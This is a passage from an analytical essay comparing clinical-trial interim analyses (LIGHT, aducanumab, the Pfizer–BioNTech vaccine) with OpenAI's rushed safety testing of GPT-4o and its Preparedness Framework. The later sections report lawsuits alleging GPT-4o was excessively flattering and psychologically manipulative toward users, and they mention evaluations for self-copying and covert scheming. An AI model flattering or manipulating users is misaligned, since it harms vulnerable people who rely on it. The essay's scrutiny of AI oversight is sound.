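95% interval ≈ hazard ratio × e^(±3.92/√d)

At LIGHT's first look, with 94 events, the interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5. At the end, with 378 events, the factor is 1.22. A drug with no effect on the heart would therefore usually give an estimate between 0.67 and 1.50 at the first look and between 0.82 and 1.22 at the end.

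LIGHT's early estimate of 0.59 was outside even the wider range. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in 75 trials. But most of the difference in cardiovascular deaths, 5 on the drug against 19 on placebo, came from patients who had already stopped taking their tablets. Nissen and colleagues report 12 such deaths on placebo and one on the drug among these patients, and it is hard to see how a drug could protect people no longer taking it.

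The monitoring committee had a rule for stopping if the drug clearly helped or harmed the heart. The rule used an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function, with looks at 50% and 75% of events. At 25% of events, a boundary of that type would have required a test statistic above 4.3, and the statistic for the early result was about 2.5.

Early results that look impressive also tend to be exaggerated. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022), the biostatistician Scott Emerson calculates the exaggeration for trials of different sizes, all testing a treatment with a true effect of 0.125 on an arbitrary scale. Among trials of 350 patients that reach statistical significance, the average estimate is 0.156. Among significant trials of 70 patients, it is 0.299, more than twice the true effect. A small trial can reach significance only if chance pushes its estimate well above the true effect. An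 early look at a large trial is exaggerated in the same way if people hear about it only when it is favourable.

### Aducanumab: stopping on a forecast

Early data can also make a drug look ineffective. A futility analysis is an interim analysis that estimates whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of showing a benefit. If it doesn't, stopping the trial spares patients the burden and side effects of a drug that probably doesn't work. Side effects were a concern with aducanumab because scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms.

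Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, report that 1,638 patients received treatment in EMERGE and 1,647 in ENGAGE. Investigators randomly assigned them to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory, thinking and everyday functioning.

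The protocol set the futility analysis for when about half the patients would have had time to complete the 78 weeks, so Biogen chose its timing before anyone had seen results. An outside company did the unblinded calculations, and the monitoring committee reviewed them.

The decision depended mainly on conditional power, which is the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. A standard formula is:

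conditional power = Φ[(Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)]

Z is the test statistic so far, t is the information fraction, and Φ is the normal probability used earlier for spending functions. θ is the expected final test statistic if the assumed effect holds throughout the trial. Z√t is the existing data's contribution to the final statistic, and θ(1 − t) is the expected contribution of the remaining data. The total has to exceed 1.96, and √(1 − t) measures how much chance can still change the total.

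The same data can give very different conditional powers, depending on the value of θ. Suppose a trial is halfway through and its test statistic is 1. If the remaining patients do as well as the earlier ones, θ is 1.41 and the conditional power is 22%. If they do as well as the planners originally hoped, in a trial designed to have a 90% chance of success, θ is 3.24 and the conditional power is 70%. If there is no further benefit, θ is 0 and the conditional power is 4%.

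Biogen's rule was to call the trials futile only if conditional power was below 20% for each dose in both trials. The statisticians pooled the data from EMERGE and ENGAGE to predict the remaining results. The trials had the same design, so the planners expected similar effects, and pooling generally gives better predictions when two trials differ only slightly.

The effects turned out to be very different. The futility analysis used data up to 26 December 2018.

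| Trial | High dose against placebo, December 2018 | Conditional power without pooling | High dose against placebo, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 18% less decline | 59% | 22% less decline (P = 0.012) |
| ENGAGE | 15% more decline | 0% | 2% more decline (P = 0.83) |

The two trials' effects nearly cancelled when pooled, so the calculation assumed almost no further benefit in EMERGE. A conditional power of 59% implies that EMERGE's test statistic was about 1.5 at the time. If we assume no further benefit, the same statistic gives a conditional power of roughly 10%, well below the 20% limit. If the statisticians had used each trial's own data, EMERGE would have passed and neither trial would have met the rule for stopping.

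The forecast also assumed that the effect would stay the same over time. Biogen made that doubtful in March 2017 when it raised the high-dose target from 6 to 10 mg per kilogram for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, who were about two-thirds of the patients. The patients in the futility analysis had joined early and so had less opportunity to get the larger dose. If aducanumab works and works better at higher doses, later patients should have done better than earlier ones. Emerson argues that Biogen should have changed the futility rule when it changed the dose, and says he would have dropped the analysis.

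The monitoring committee recommended stopping, and on 21 March 2019 Biogen and its partner Eisai ended both trials. Biogen (2019) announced that the trials were unlikely to succeed and that safety was not the reason for stopping. By then the data behind the decision were 12 weeks old. Emerson estimates that 15 to 20% more statistical information had become available by March. The rule was not binding, so Biogen could have examined the newer data before accepting the recommendation, though Emerson finds it unclear whether the company did.

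After stopping the trials, Biogen analysed all the data collected up to the day before the announcement, 65% more observations than the futility analysis had used. In this larger dataset, EMERGE met its main goal but ENGAGE did not. Biogen then announced that it would apply for approval.

Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, concede that someone should have checked the assumptions at the time, but they defend the final results. The investigators collected the data under blinded conditions before the stop was announced, and the company analysed them by the original plan, excluding only later data. The futility analysis also did not use up any of the permitted false-positive risk, because it gave the company no chance to declare the drug effective.

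Emerson largely agrees that stopping for futility did not invalidate the results, but he thinks the rule itself was the problem. He would have required a conditional power below 1.5% in both trials, and would have included patients who had completed only part of the treatment. If a drug works as well as planned and a single trial of it has a 90% chance of success, a 20% threshold would stop the trial about 9% of the time, and a 1.5% threshold about 2% of the time. These figures are for conditional power calculated at the halfway point, assuming the current trend continues. Some of the stopped trials would have failed anyway, but the higher threshold would stop more trials that would have succeeded.

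Stopping also froze EMERGE's result at a time when it looked good. More data might have strengthened it or, as in LIGHT, weakened it. Only 55% of the patients had completed the study, and Emerson estimated that the two trials ended with about 75% of the information originally planned.

### The dispute at the FDA

The FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether EMERGE was enough. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*, the clinical reviewers thought ENGAGE did not cancel out EMERGE's persuasive result. ENGAGE might have failed because of the change in dosing, or because it happened to include more patients whose disease progressed unusually fast. The statistical reviewers wanted a new trial. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* quotes them calling the evidence "compellingly conflicting".

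The dosing explanation has some support. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE when the dose changed, so fewer of its patients could benefit from the change. In EMERGE, 29% of the high-dose group received all 14 possible doses at 10 mg per kilogram, compared with 22% in ENGAGE. But that gap is small, and in ENGAGE high-dose patients did slightly worse on the main outcome than low-dose patients. Emerson points out that the dosing changes do not explain this.

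Biogen's scientists argued that EMERGE was unlikely to be a false positive because the high dose also did better than placebo on three other measures of memory and daily functioning. But all four measures come from the same patients. If chance put people whose disease progresses more slowly in the high-dose group, all four would probably look better.

Choosing the better of two trials after seeing both also makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing, each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, and the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. Regulators usually ask for two successful trials partly to avoid this. Treating EMERGE as the main trial and explaining away ENGAGE removes that protection.

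In November 2020 the FDA put the question to an advisory committee of outside experts. Ten voted against the drug, one abstained and nobody voted in favour. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the committee thought EMERGE's result might not be real and recommended another trial. Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) criticised the agency for working too closely with Biogen during the review.

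Stopping the two trials was the right decision if the outside experts were right to doubt the drug, even though the futility analysis's forecast for EMERGE was wrong. But if aducanumab does slow the disease, stopping early left Biogen without the evidence it needed to prove it. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through its accelerated pathway because it reduced amyloid in the brain, and left it to a further trial to test whether it helped patients.

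## The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial: a planned look dropped under pressure for speed

Biogen kept to its planned futility analysis even after a change of dose had made the forecast less reliable. In the autumn of 2020, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech instead dropped the first planned look in their COVID-19 vaccine trial before it had taken place. They announced their first results on 9 November, six days after the American presidential election. Donald Trump, who lost the election, accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding the news back. The companies had good scientific reasons for the change, but the way they made it gave them a lot of control over the date of the first results.

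### A timetable based on cases

BioNTech sponsored the trial and Pfizer ran it. Participants received two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, about three weeks apart. Pfizer's protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, originally scheduled interim analyses after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases of COVID-19 and a final analysis after 164. For the main analysis, a case was someone with no sign of earlier infection who developed laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 at least seven days after the second injection.

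Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness. With two groups of equal size, it is roughly 1 minus the ratio of cases in the vaccine group to cases in the placebo group.

| Total cases | Success if the vaccine group has at most | Efficacy at that limit | Futile if the vaccine group has at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% | 15 |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% | 26 |
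| 92 | 25 | 62.7% | 35 |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% | no test |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% | no test |

The limits come from a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about the vaccine and updates it as cases arrive. If VE is the true efficacy, the vaccine group's expected share of all cases is

θ = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE)

A useless vaccine gives a θ of 0.5, and one with 90% efficacy gives about 0.09. The statisticians started from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, a beta distribution with parameters 0.7 and 1, centred on an efficacy of 30%. The method adds the number of vaccine cases to the first parameter and the number of placebo cases to the second. The vaccine succeeds if the updated probability that its efficacy exceeds 30% is above 99.5% at an interim look, or above 98.6% at the final analysis. The planners chose these thresholds to keep the overall false-positive risk at 2.5%.

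The planners counted cases instead of days because only cases can show whether the vaccine works, and nobody knew how fast the virus would spread. An analysis on a fixed date might have had ten cases or two hundred. Going from 32 cases to 62 takes between two weeks and a month at one or two cases a day, but only three days at ten a day. An effective vaccine also slows the count, because it prevents most of the cases among the half of participants who receive it.

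Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, told the journal Science in November 2020 that the companies planned an early look at 32 cases because they had assumed the virus would spread slowly. If the vaccine looked excellent at that point and the next 30 cases were months away, he thought waiting would be a mistake. The early look also gave Pfizer a chance to report before its competitors.

Some outside experts thought 32 cases were too few for a first look, which several other COVID-19 vaccine trials planned at about 50. A result of 6 cases in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group would have counted as a success, but it is compatible with a true efficacy from roughly 40% to 90%. A modestly effective vaccine could also have appeared futile by chance. By the protocol's calculations, a vaccine with 50% efficacy, the minimum the FDA had set in June, had a 7.8% chance of appearing futile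 at 32 cases and a 5.4% chance of success.

### October and November 2020

As late as 29 September, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was projecting results by the end of October. In mid-October, according to Science, the companies had still not confirmed 32 cases. But infections were rising quickly in the United States, where most of the trial's sites were, and the number of cases in the trial rose from one or two a day to ten or more.

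The FDA wanted any request for emergency authorisation to be based on more cases. Kathrin Jansen, who led vaccine research at Pfizer, said the agency had "strongly recommended" dropping the 32-case look. At the new pace, the companies expected to reach 62 cases soon after 32, so waiting for a stronger first analysis would add little delay. Sahin called the change the companies' own decision. The two accounts can both be true, since the FDA could recommend a change and leave the companies to request it.

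The old plan still applied until the FDA approved the new one. If the laboratory confirmed a 32nd case before then, the protocol would require the companies to analyse the data and report the result to the FDA, and securities law might require them to publish it. They therefore stored nasal swabs from participants with suspected COVID-19 without testing them, which kept those cases from being confirmed. William Gruber, a senior Pfizer vaccine researcher, told STAT that the pause in testing began in late October and that the FDA knew about it (*Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective*, 2020).

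On 27 October Bourla told investors that the trial had not reached 32 cases. On 29 October Buntz (2020) reported that financial analysts disagreed about what the lack of an analysis meant. The companies amended the protocol the same day to remove the 32-case look, citing operational reasons.

The FDA approved the changes on 3 November, election day. Science reports that the trial reached 62 cases the same day. The laboratory needed several days to test the stored swabs while new ones kept arriving, and when the data monitoring committee met on 8 November, it had 94 cases to analyse.

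The committee found an efficacy above 90%, which Pfizer (2020) announced the next morning. No more than about 8 of the 94 cases were therefore in the vaccine group, whereas the original plan would have accepted 25 out of 92. The final analysis later in November had 170 cases instead of the planned 164. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper from German and Austrian allergy societies, reports 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95% (95% interval 90.3% to 97.6%).

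### Two months of safety data

The FDA also set a condition based on time instead of cases. In guidance published in October 2020, it asked for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the final dose before a company applied for emergency authorisation. This meant that at least half of the participants had to be two months past their last injection.

Even a perfect efficacy result could not shorten this period. The main part of the trial began on 27 July, so the first participants had their second injection in mid-August and completed two months in mid-October. The median participant joined later and so reached two months later. Bourla acknowledged in an open letter on 16 October that Pfizer could not apply before the third week of November, even if it knew by the end of October that the vaccine worked.

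The main argument for the rule was that most vaccine side effects appear within two months of the last dose. An early efficacy analysis can't replace two months of follow-up, because if cases occur quickly, a trial can show that a vaccine prevents illness when many participants are only a week or two past their second injection. The authorities also planned to offer this vaccine to very large numbers of healthy people, who had less to gain from a risk than the patients in most drug trials. The FDA hoped the longer follow-up would increase public confidence in the vaccines.

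Waiting two months helps detect late side effects, but does much less to detect rare ones. By 8 November, 38,955 people had received a second injection, about half of them presumably of the vaccine. If none of about 19,500 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,500. Detecting rarer side effects takes more people, so monitoring had to continue after authorisation. Pfizer also planned to follow the participants for two years after their second dose.

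The Trump administration tried to block the two-month requirement, and Trump later accused the FDA and the Democrats of denying him a vaccine success before the election. There was also a serious public-health objection. Infections were setting records and hospitals were close to full, so more people could die if an effective vaccine was distributed later. "To me, every day counts," Sahin told Science, though he was talking about the number of cases for the first look.

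The efficacy result came on 9 November and the safety data were due in the third week of the month, so the requirement held up the application by two weeks at most. If a look in late October had been successful, the wait would have been closer to a month. The effect of the delay also depended on supply. Pfizer expected to make up to 50 million doses worldwide by the end of 2020, enough for 25 million people, and it could keep manufacturing during the wait. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

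In *Pfizer accused of delaying vaccine results to sway 2020 election*, Demasi argues that the FDA's two-month rule restricted when companies could apply for authorisation, not when they could publish interim results. The rule therefore does not explain why the efficacy result came after the election. Demasi, a critic of the company, also thinks earlier results would probably have made little difference to public health. Dropping the 32-case look delayed the announcement, but because of the safety requirement it almost certainly did not delay the first vaccinations.

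### When a sponsor may change the schedule

A sponsor has a good case for changing the schedule of interim analyses mid-trial if the people deciding have not seen the comparison between groups and act before the analysis is due. The regulator and an ethics committee should agree before the change takes effect, and the sponsor should publish its reasons at the time. Pfizer and BioNTech met the first condition fairly clearly and the others only in part.

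According to the protocol, a separate team of unblinded statisticians would do the interim analyses, and the monitoring committee had only outside members. Nobody had done an efficacy analysis when the companies asked for the change. Even after the committee met, Jansen and Sahin said they did not have the exact numbers. This blinding depends on the statisticians not sharing what they know, but the companies also had little to gain from a leak. The final split of 8 cases in the vaccine group to 162 in the placebo group suggests that the vaccine would easily have passed at 32 cases, so the companies did not need to skip that look to get a better result. Dropping a look also removes one chance of a false positive.

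Blinding protects a trial's result, but it doesn't prevent a sponsor from choosing a convenient date for the announcement. Pfizer's staff could take the election date into account without knowing which participants had received the vaccine.

It is less clear whether the companies acted before the look was due. They asked for the change before they had 32 confirmed cases, but some of the stored swabs may already have been positive. Science concluded that the trial might have reached 32 cases before the election without anyone knowing. Critics who have examined case records that later became public say that a participant gave the 32nd positive swab in early October. Pfizer counted a case only once a test had confirmed it, which was later than the date of the swab. But if the critics are right, a pause that began in late October does not fully explain why the first look had not happened by then.

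The FDA recommended and approved the change, and the protocol required an ethics committee to approve amendments before they took effect, unless they were needed to remove an immediate danger to participants. In the companies' account, the monitoring committee, which only advised Pfizer, had no role in the decision. The committee could not analyse cases until the laboratory had confirmed them, so when the companies paused the tests, they also delayed its first look at efficacy.

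The pause in testing is the hardest part of the episode to defend. An event-driven schedule is meant to prevent the sponsor from choosing the date of an analysis, but the sponsor can still control it by deciding when to test. The companies could have asked an outside laboratory to continue testing and report the count only to the unblinded statisticians. But the old protocol might then have required the 32-case analysis, which the FDA thought too small. The FDA could have avoided the problem by ruling on the request faster or by suspending that analysis while it decided.

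The companies were open about the change, but late. Pfizer disclosed in its 9 November announcement that it had dropped the 32-case look after discussion with the FDA, and the companies posted the updated protocol. The announcement did not mention the stored swabs, which became public through interviews. The phrase "operational reasons" also explained much less than Jansen's account of faster infections and stronger evidence. If Pfizer had explained the change and the pause in October, people would have had less reason to suspect that it invented the reasons afterwards.

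### The accusation of political delay

Trump's supporters criticised the companies for looking at the data too late, after scientists had criticised them for planning to look too early. Jesse Goodman, a former FDA vaccine scientist, sided with the scientists, telling UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, that the larger number of cases increased confidence in the preliminary results. In November 2020, the journal Science reported finding no evidence that the election had influenced the decision to drop the early look, and both companies denied that it had.

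A more specific accusation emerged in 2025. The drug company GSK told Congress about conversations in November 2024 with Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine scientist who had joined GSK from Pfizer. The House Judiciary Committee (2025), in a letter to Dormitzer, repeats GSK's account that three senior Pfizer research executives were involved in deliberately slowing clinical testing so that it would not finish before the 2020 election. GSK said that Dormitzer described a slowdown in producing results, not the concealment of finished ones.

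Dormitzer rejected this account and told the committee that the idea of a plot against Trump was a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). In an earlier statement quoted in Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data*, he said he and his colleagues did everything they could to reach the FDA as early as possible. He had declined a voluntary interview, and the committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed him in June 2025.

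GSK's account is second-hand, it dates from four years after the events, and the man quoted in it denies it. Pfizer also had a strong commercial reason to hurry. Its competitor Moderna announced 94.5% efficacy only a week later, as The Scientist reports in *Pfizer’s COVID-19 Vaccine 90 Percent Effective*, so Pfizer would have lost its lead if it had waited slightly longer. But the pause in testing did slow the confirmation of cases just before the election, and the companies chose it knowingly. The FDA's request for more cases and the wish to follow the protocol are enough to explain that choice, though it remains possible that someone also welcomed the later date.

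## GPT-4o in 2024: safety tests fitted into one week

Pfizer and BioNTech could influence the date of their first analysis, but they had nothing to announce until enough trial participants had fallen ill. OpenAI had no such minimum to reach before it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Its leaders set the date, and staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI later conceded that the schedule was tight. The evidence that more time would have changed the decision is weak, partly because the model was probably far from dangerous in most of the ways the company tested.

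GPT-4o accepts text, sound, images and video, and can answer aloud. Its launch was the first big test of safety rules that OpenAI had published five months earlier.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, set rules for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or gather resources without human help. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below.

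A Preparedness team runs the tests and reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Like a trial's monitoring committee, the group only advises. But OpenAI added that its leaders could decide without the group, so that a slow review by the group could not delay a decision.

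OpenAI's framework set a threshold but no minimum time for running the tests or for the advisory group to study the results. The company promised to test before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch any significant change in ability. It also promised independent outside audits but left their timing to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. It did foresee some of the pressure, since it planned yearly safety drills that could include stress tests against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

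### From the framework to the launch

The first detailed account of the tests came from a Washington Post report of July 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, added more in October. OpenAI gave its own version of the testing in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Together they give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
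|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the framework |
| Early March 2024 | Outside testers begin work on early checkpoints |
| April | The Preparedness team and company leaders agree on a fallback plan |
| A few weeks before launch | The team starts rehearsing the tests |
| Before the tests begin | OpenAI invites employees to a launch party |
| The last days before launch | The team tests the model for catastrophic risks |
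| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| Late June | Outside testers finish the work described in the system card |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

According to people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI chose the date mainly to get attention before Google, which was due to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

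One person complained to the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The invitations suggest that the company was treating the launch date as settled before it had the test results. They do not show that anyone would have ignored a bad result, because companies often book celebrations early and many employees expected GPT-4o to pass.

The fallback plan is a point in OpenAI's favour. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that he saw in April how little time there would be and raised it with leaders including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the team found anything alarming in the tests, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already-tested version of GPT-4o. The team also booked human evaluators in several cities, for hundreds of thousands of dollars, to start as soon as the model arrived. It warned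 the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

As in a clinical trial, the people in charge had therefore decided what to do about a bad result before they saw one. But their plan let them change the model and keep the launch date. The plan could work only if the team found the problem, and recognised it as one, before 13 May.

### What staff said and what OpenAI conceded

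Three people told the Post anonymously that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one said. A source told Kahn and colleagues about nine days of testing in which people worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, the source said. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change.

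The Preparedness representative, who also spoke anonymously but on the team's behalf, conceded that the tests took place in a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He called this "just not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its approach, but maintained that a week was enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

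The accounts disagree about whether the team finished testing, which matters more than whether it had a week or nine days. Those two figures may count from different starting points. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, the tests were not entirely complete or verified at launch, although the team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release. The team may have run every planned test but not checked all the results. According to the technology site Beebom, a September 2024 Wall Street Journal article also described nine days of tests and said that researchers had no time to double-check their results.

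All three news organisations relied heavily on anonymous insiders, and some of the same people may have spoken to more than one of them. Two former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but his complaint was about the company's culture in general. William Saunders, who had left in February, before these tests took place, described safety work rushed to meet shipping dates.

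OpenAI tested GPT-4o for more than one week. Its system card describes evaluations throughout training, followed by a "final sweep" before launch. The company also gave more than 100 outside testers access to various checkpoints from early March. The dispute is mainly about the final round of catastrophic-risk tests, which was the best chance to examine the model that the public would use.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's launch date but released the model without its new voice feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company postponed the feature to the autumn for more safety tests. The later outside testing, which continued for about six weeks after launch, included work on that feature.

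### Did one week break the rules?

A week of testing probably did not violate the framework, because OpenAI had not promised to test for any particular length of time. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall, which was low enough for release. The advisory group reviewed the results, and the rules did not entitle it to more time.

If some tests were unfinished on 13 May, the case is less clear. The framework made release conditional on a rating, and a rating based on incomplete tests seems to have little point. But OpenAI had not said that every test must be complete and checked first, so it could argue that a preliminary rating was enough.

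In the framework, OpenAI also promised to keep a scorecard with a rating for each category of risk. At launch it announced only that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any category. In late July it added an overall rating of medium to its launch page, and it published the separate ratings with the system card on 8 August, almost three months after launch. The framework contained no deadline for publishing them, so the delay was not clearly a breach either. But until August, outsiders could not see how close the model was to the limit in each category, or how the company had measured it.

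Two external evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-4o late, after OpenAI had released the text version. The framework allowed this because it did not require an audit before each launch.

In a drug trial, a stopping boundary comes with a schedule for when the committee will apply it. OpenAI had written an equivalent boundary but no schedule, so its managers could follow every written rule and still let the launch date determine how much testing took place.

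### Would more time have changed the result?

The most serious claim is that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasion. The Wall Street Journal attributed this finding to a later analysis, in an article that Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) dates to 27 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues similarly heard that a safety researcher told coworkers after the launch that the model might deserve a rating of "high". With that rating, OpenAI could not have released it without further safeguards.

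OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that medium was the correct rating. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. Such use is weak evidence on persuasion, since people persuaded of something false may not know it.

The persuasion results in the system card are far below the framework's high rating. The framework rates a model medium if it is about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and high if it is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's political opinions, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put it just above the medium threshold.

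In a study with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its spoken conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect on opinions had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

These figures make a high rating seem unlikely, but they don't settle the dispute. The system card's section on persuasion mentions neither the tests that produced the higher rating nor the flaw that OpenAI says it found in them. The definition of high is also vague, and OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative. With more time before launch, OpenAI might have found out whether the researcher was right or the later tests were flawed. If the tests were flawed, it might also have avoided a dispute about a model it had already released.

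GPT-4o was much further from the limits in the other categories. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 attempts at complete tasks testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Apollo Research, which tested it after the launch, thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims with disastrous results. A few more weeks of testing in these areas would probably have led to the same decision.

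That doesn't show that a week is long enough in general. Even hurried tests will usually give the right answer when a model is far below a threshold. Errors become more likely to matter as models approach the threshold, which is when testers most need time to repeat a surprising result.

The framework also left out emotional dependence on a chatbot, a harm that became prominent later. OpenAI reported in the system card that during early testing, some users spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI called for studies of how such attachments develop over longer periods. Even a month of the planned tests might have missed the problem, because they were not designed to detect it and because dependence can take a long time to develop.

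### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o harmed users' mental health. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California state courts for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

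These claims are still allegations. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese log of corporate incidents, listed the seven suits as ongoing in November 2026. The claim that GPT-4o was released early is consistent with what anonymous staff told reporters about the schedule. But the staff were describing tests for catastrophic risks, while the suits concern flattery and manipulation, so the press reports are not direct evidence of the warnings the plaintiffs describe.

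The plaintiffs would also have to connect the release date to the harm. OpenAI continued to change GPT-4o after May 2024, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because it flattered users too much. People who used the model in 2025 therefore may not have been using the version the team tested before launch. Longer testing in 2024 might have led OpenAI to design the product differently, but it could not have caught a fault introduced by a later update.

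*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a suit over GPT-4o by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state suits make broader claims about ChatGPT, and their existence does not confirm what happened in the week before GPT-4o's launch.

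### The board committee's power to delay

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month of the launch. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In September the company made it an independent board committee that no longer included Altman and was led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

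On paper this is more power than a trial's monitoring committee has, but OpenAI's committee depends on company leaders to brief it on the tests, whereas a trial's committee gets its results from statisticians. The power was not entirely new, because the board could already reverse a release decision under the 2023 framework.

The committee's first prominent case was o1, a model that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Some staff thought it was not safe enough or not ready, but Altman wanted a fast launch to impress investors, according to a source for Kahn and colleagues. The committee reviewed the safety assessment, and two members, Kolter and the retired general Paul Nakasone, later defended the release as an example of rigorous testing. The public statements do not show whether they judged the staff's worries to be unfounded or never heard them in full.

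In October 2025 the committee became part of agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He said it could "request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards were in place. That sounds slightly weaker than the authority to delay releases that OpenAI had announced. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

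OpenAI has postponed releases since then, but no public evidence shows that the committee ordered the delays. In July 2025 the company delayed a model that it planned to let anyone download. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) describes this as caution by the company. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in 2026, it explained its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) without mentioning the committee.

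OpenAI has also changed the framework. In April 2025 it added automated tests that it could run more often, because it was now improving models more frequently. According to the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group still advises, the company's leaders still decide, and the board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, which some critics quoted by Fortune (2025) opposed. A finding like the disputed one about GPT-4o would therefore no longer block a release. Despite the promise of more time, testers of another OpenAI model, o3, again said in 2025 that they had too little.

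## OpenAI's o3 in 2025: days or weeks for testers

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI's staff had tested GPT-4o in about a week. The company was now about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. But METR, one of o3's external evaluators, had about three weeks, longer than it got for GPT-4.5 two months earlier. Both accounts are probably accurate, because OpenAI's testers did not all get the same access.

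### What the testers told the Financial Times

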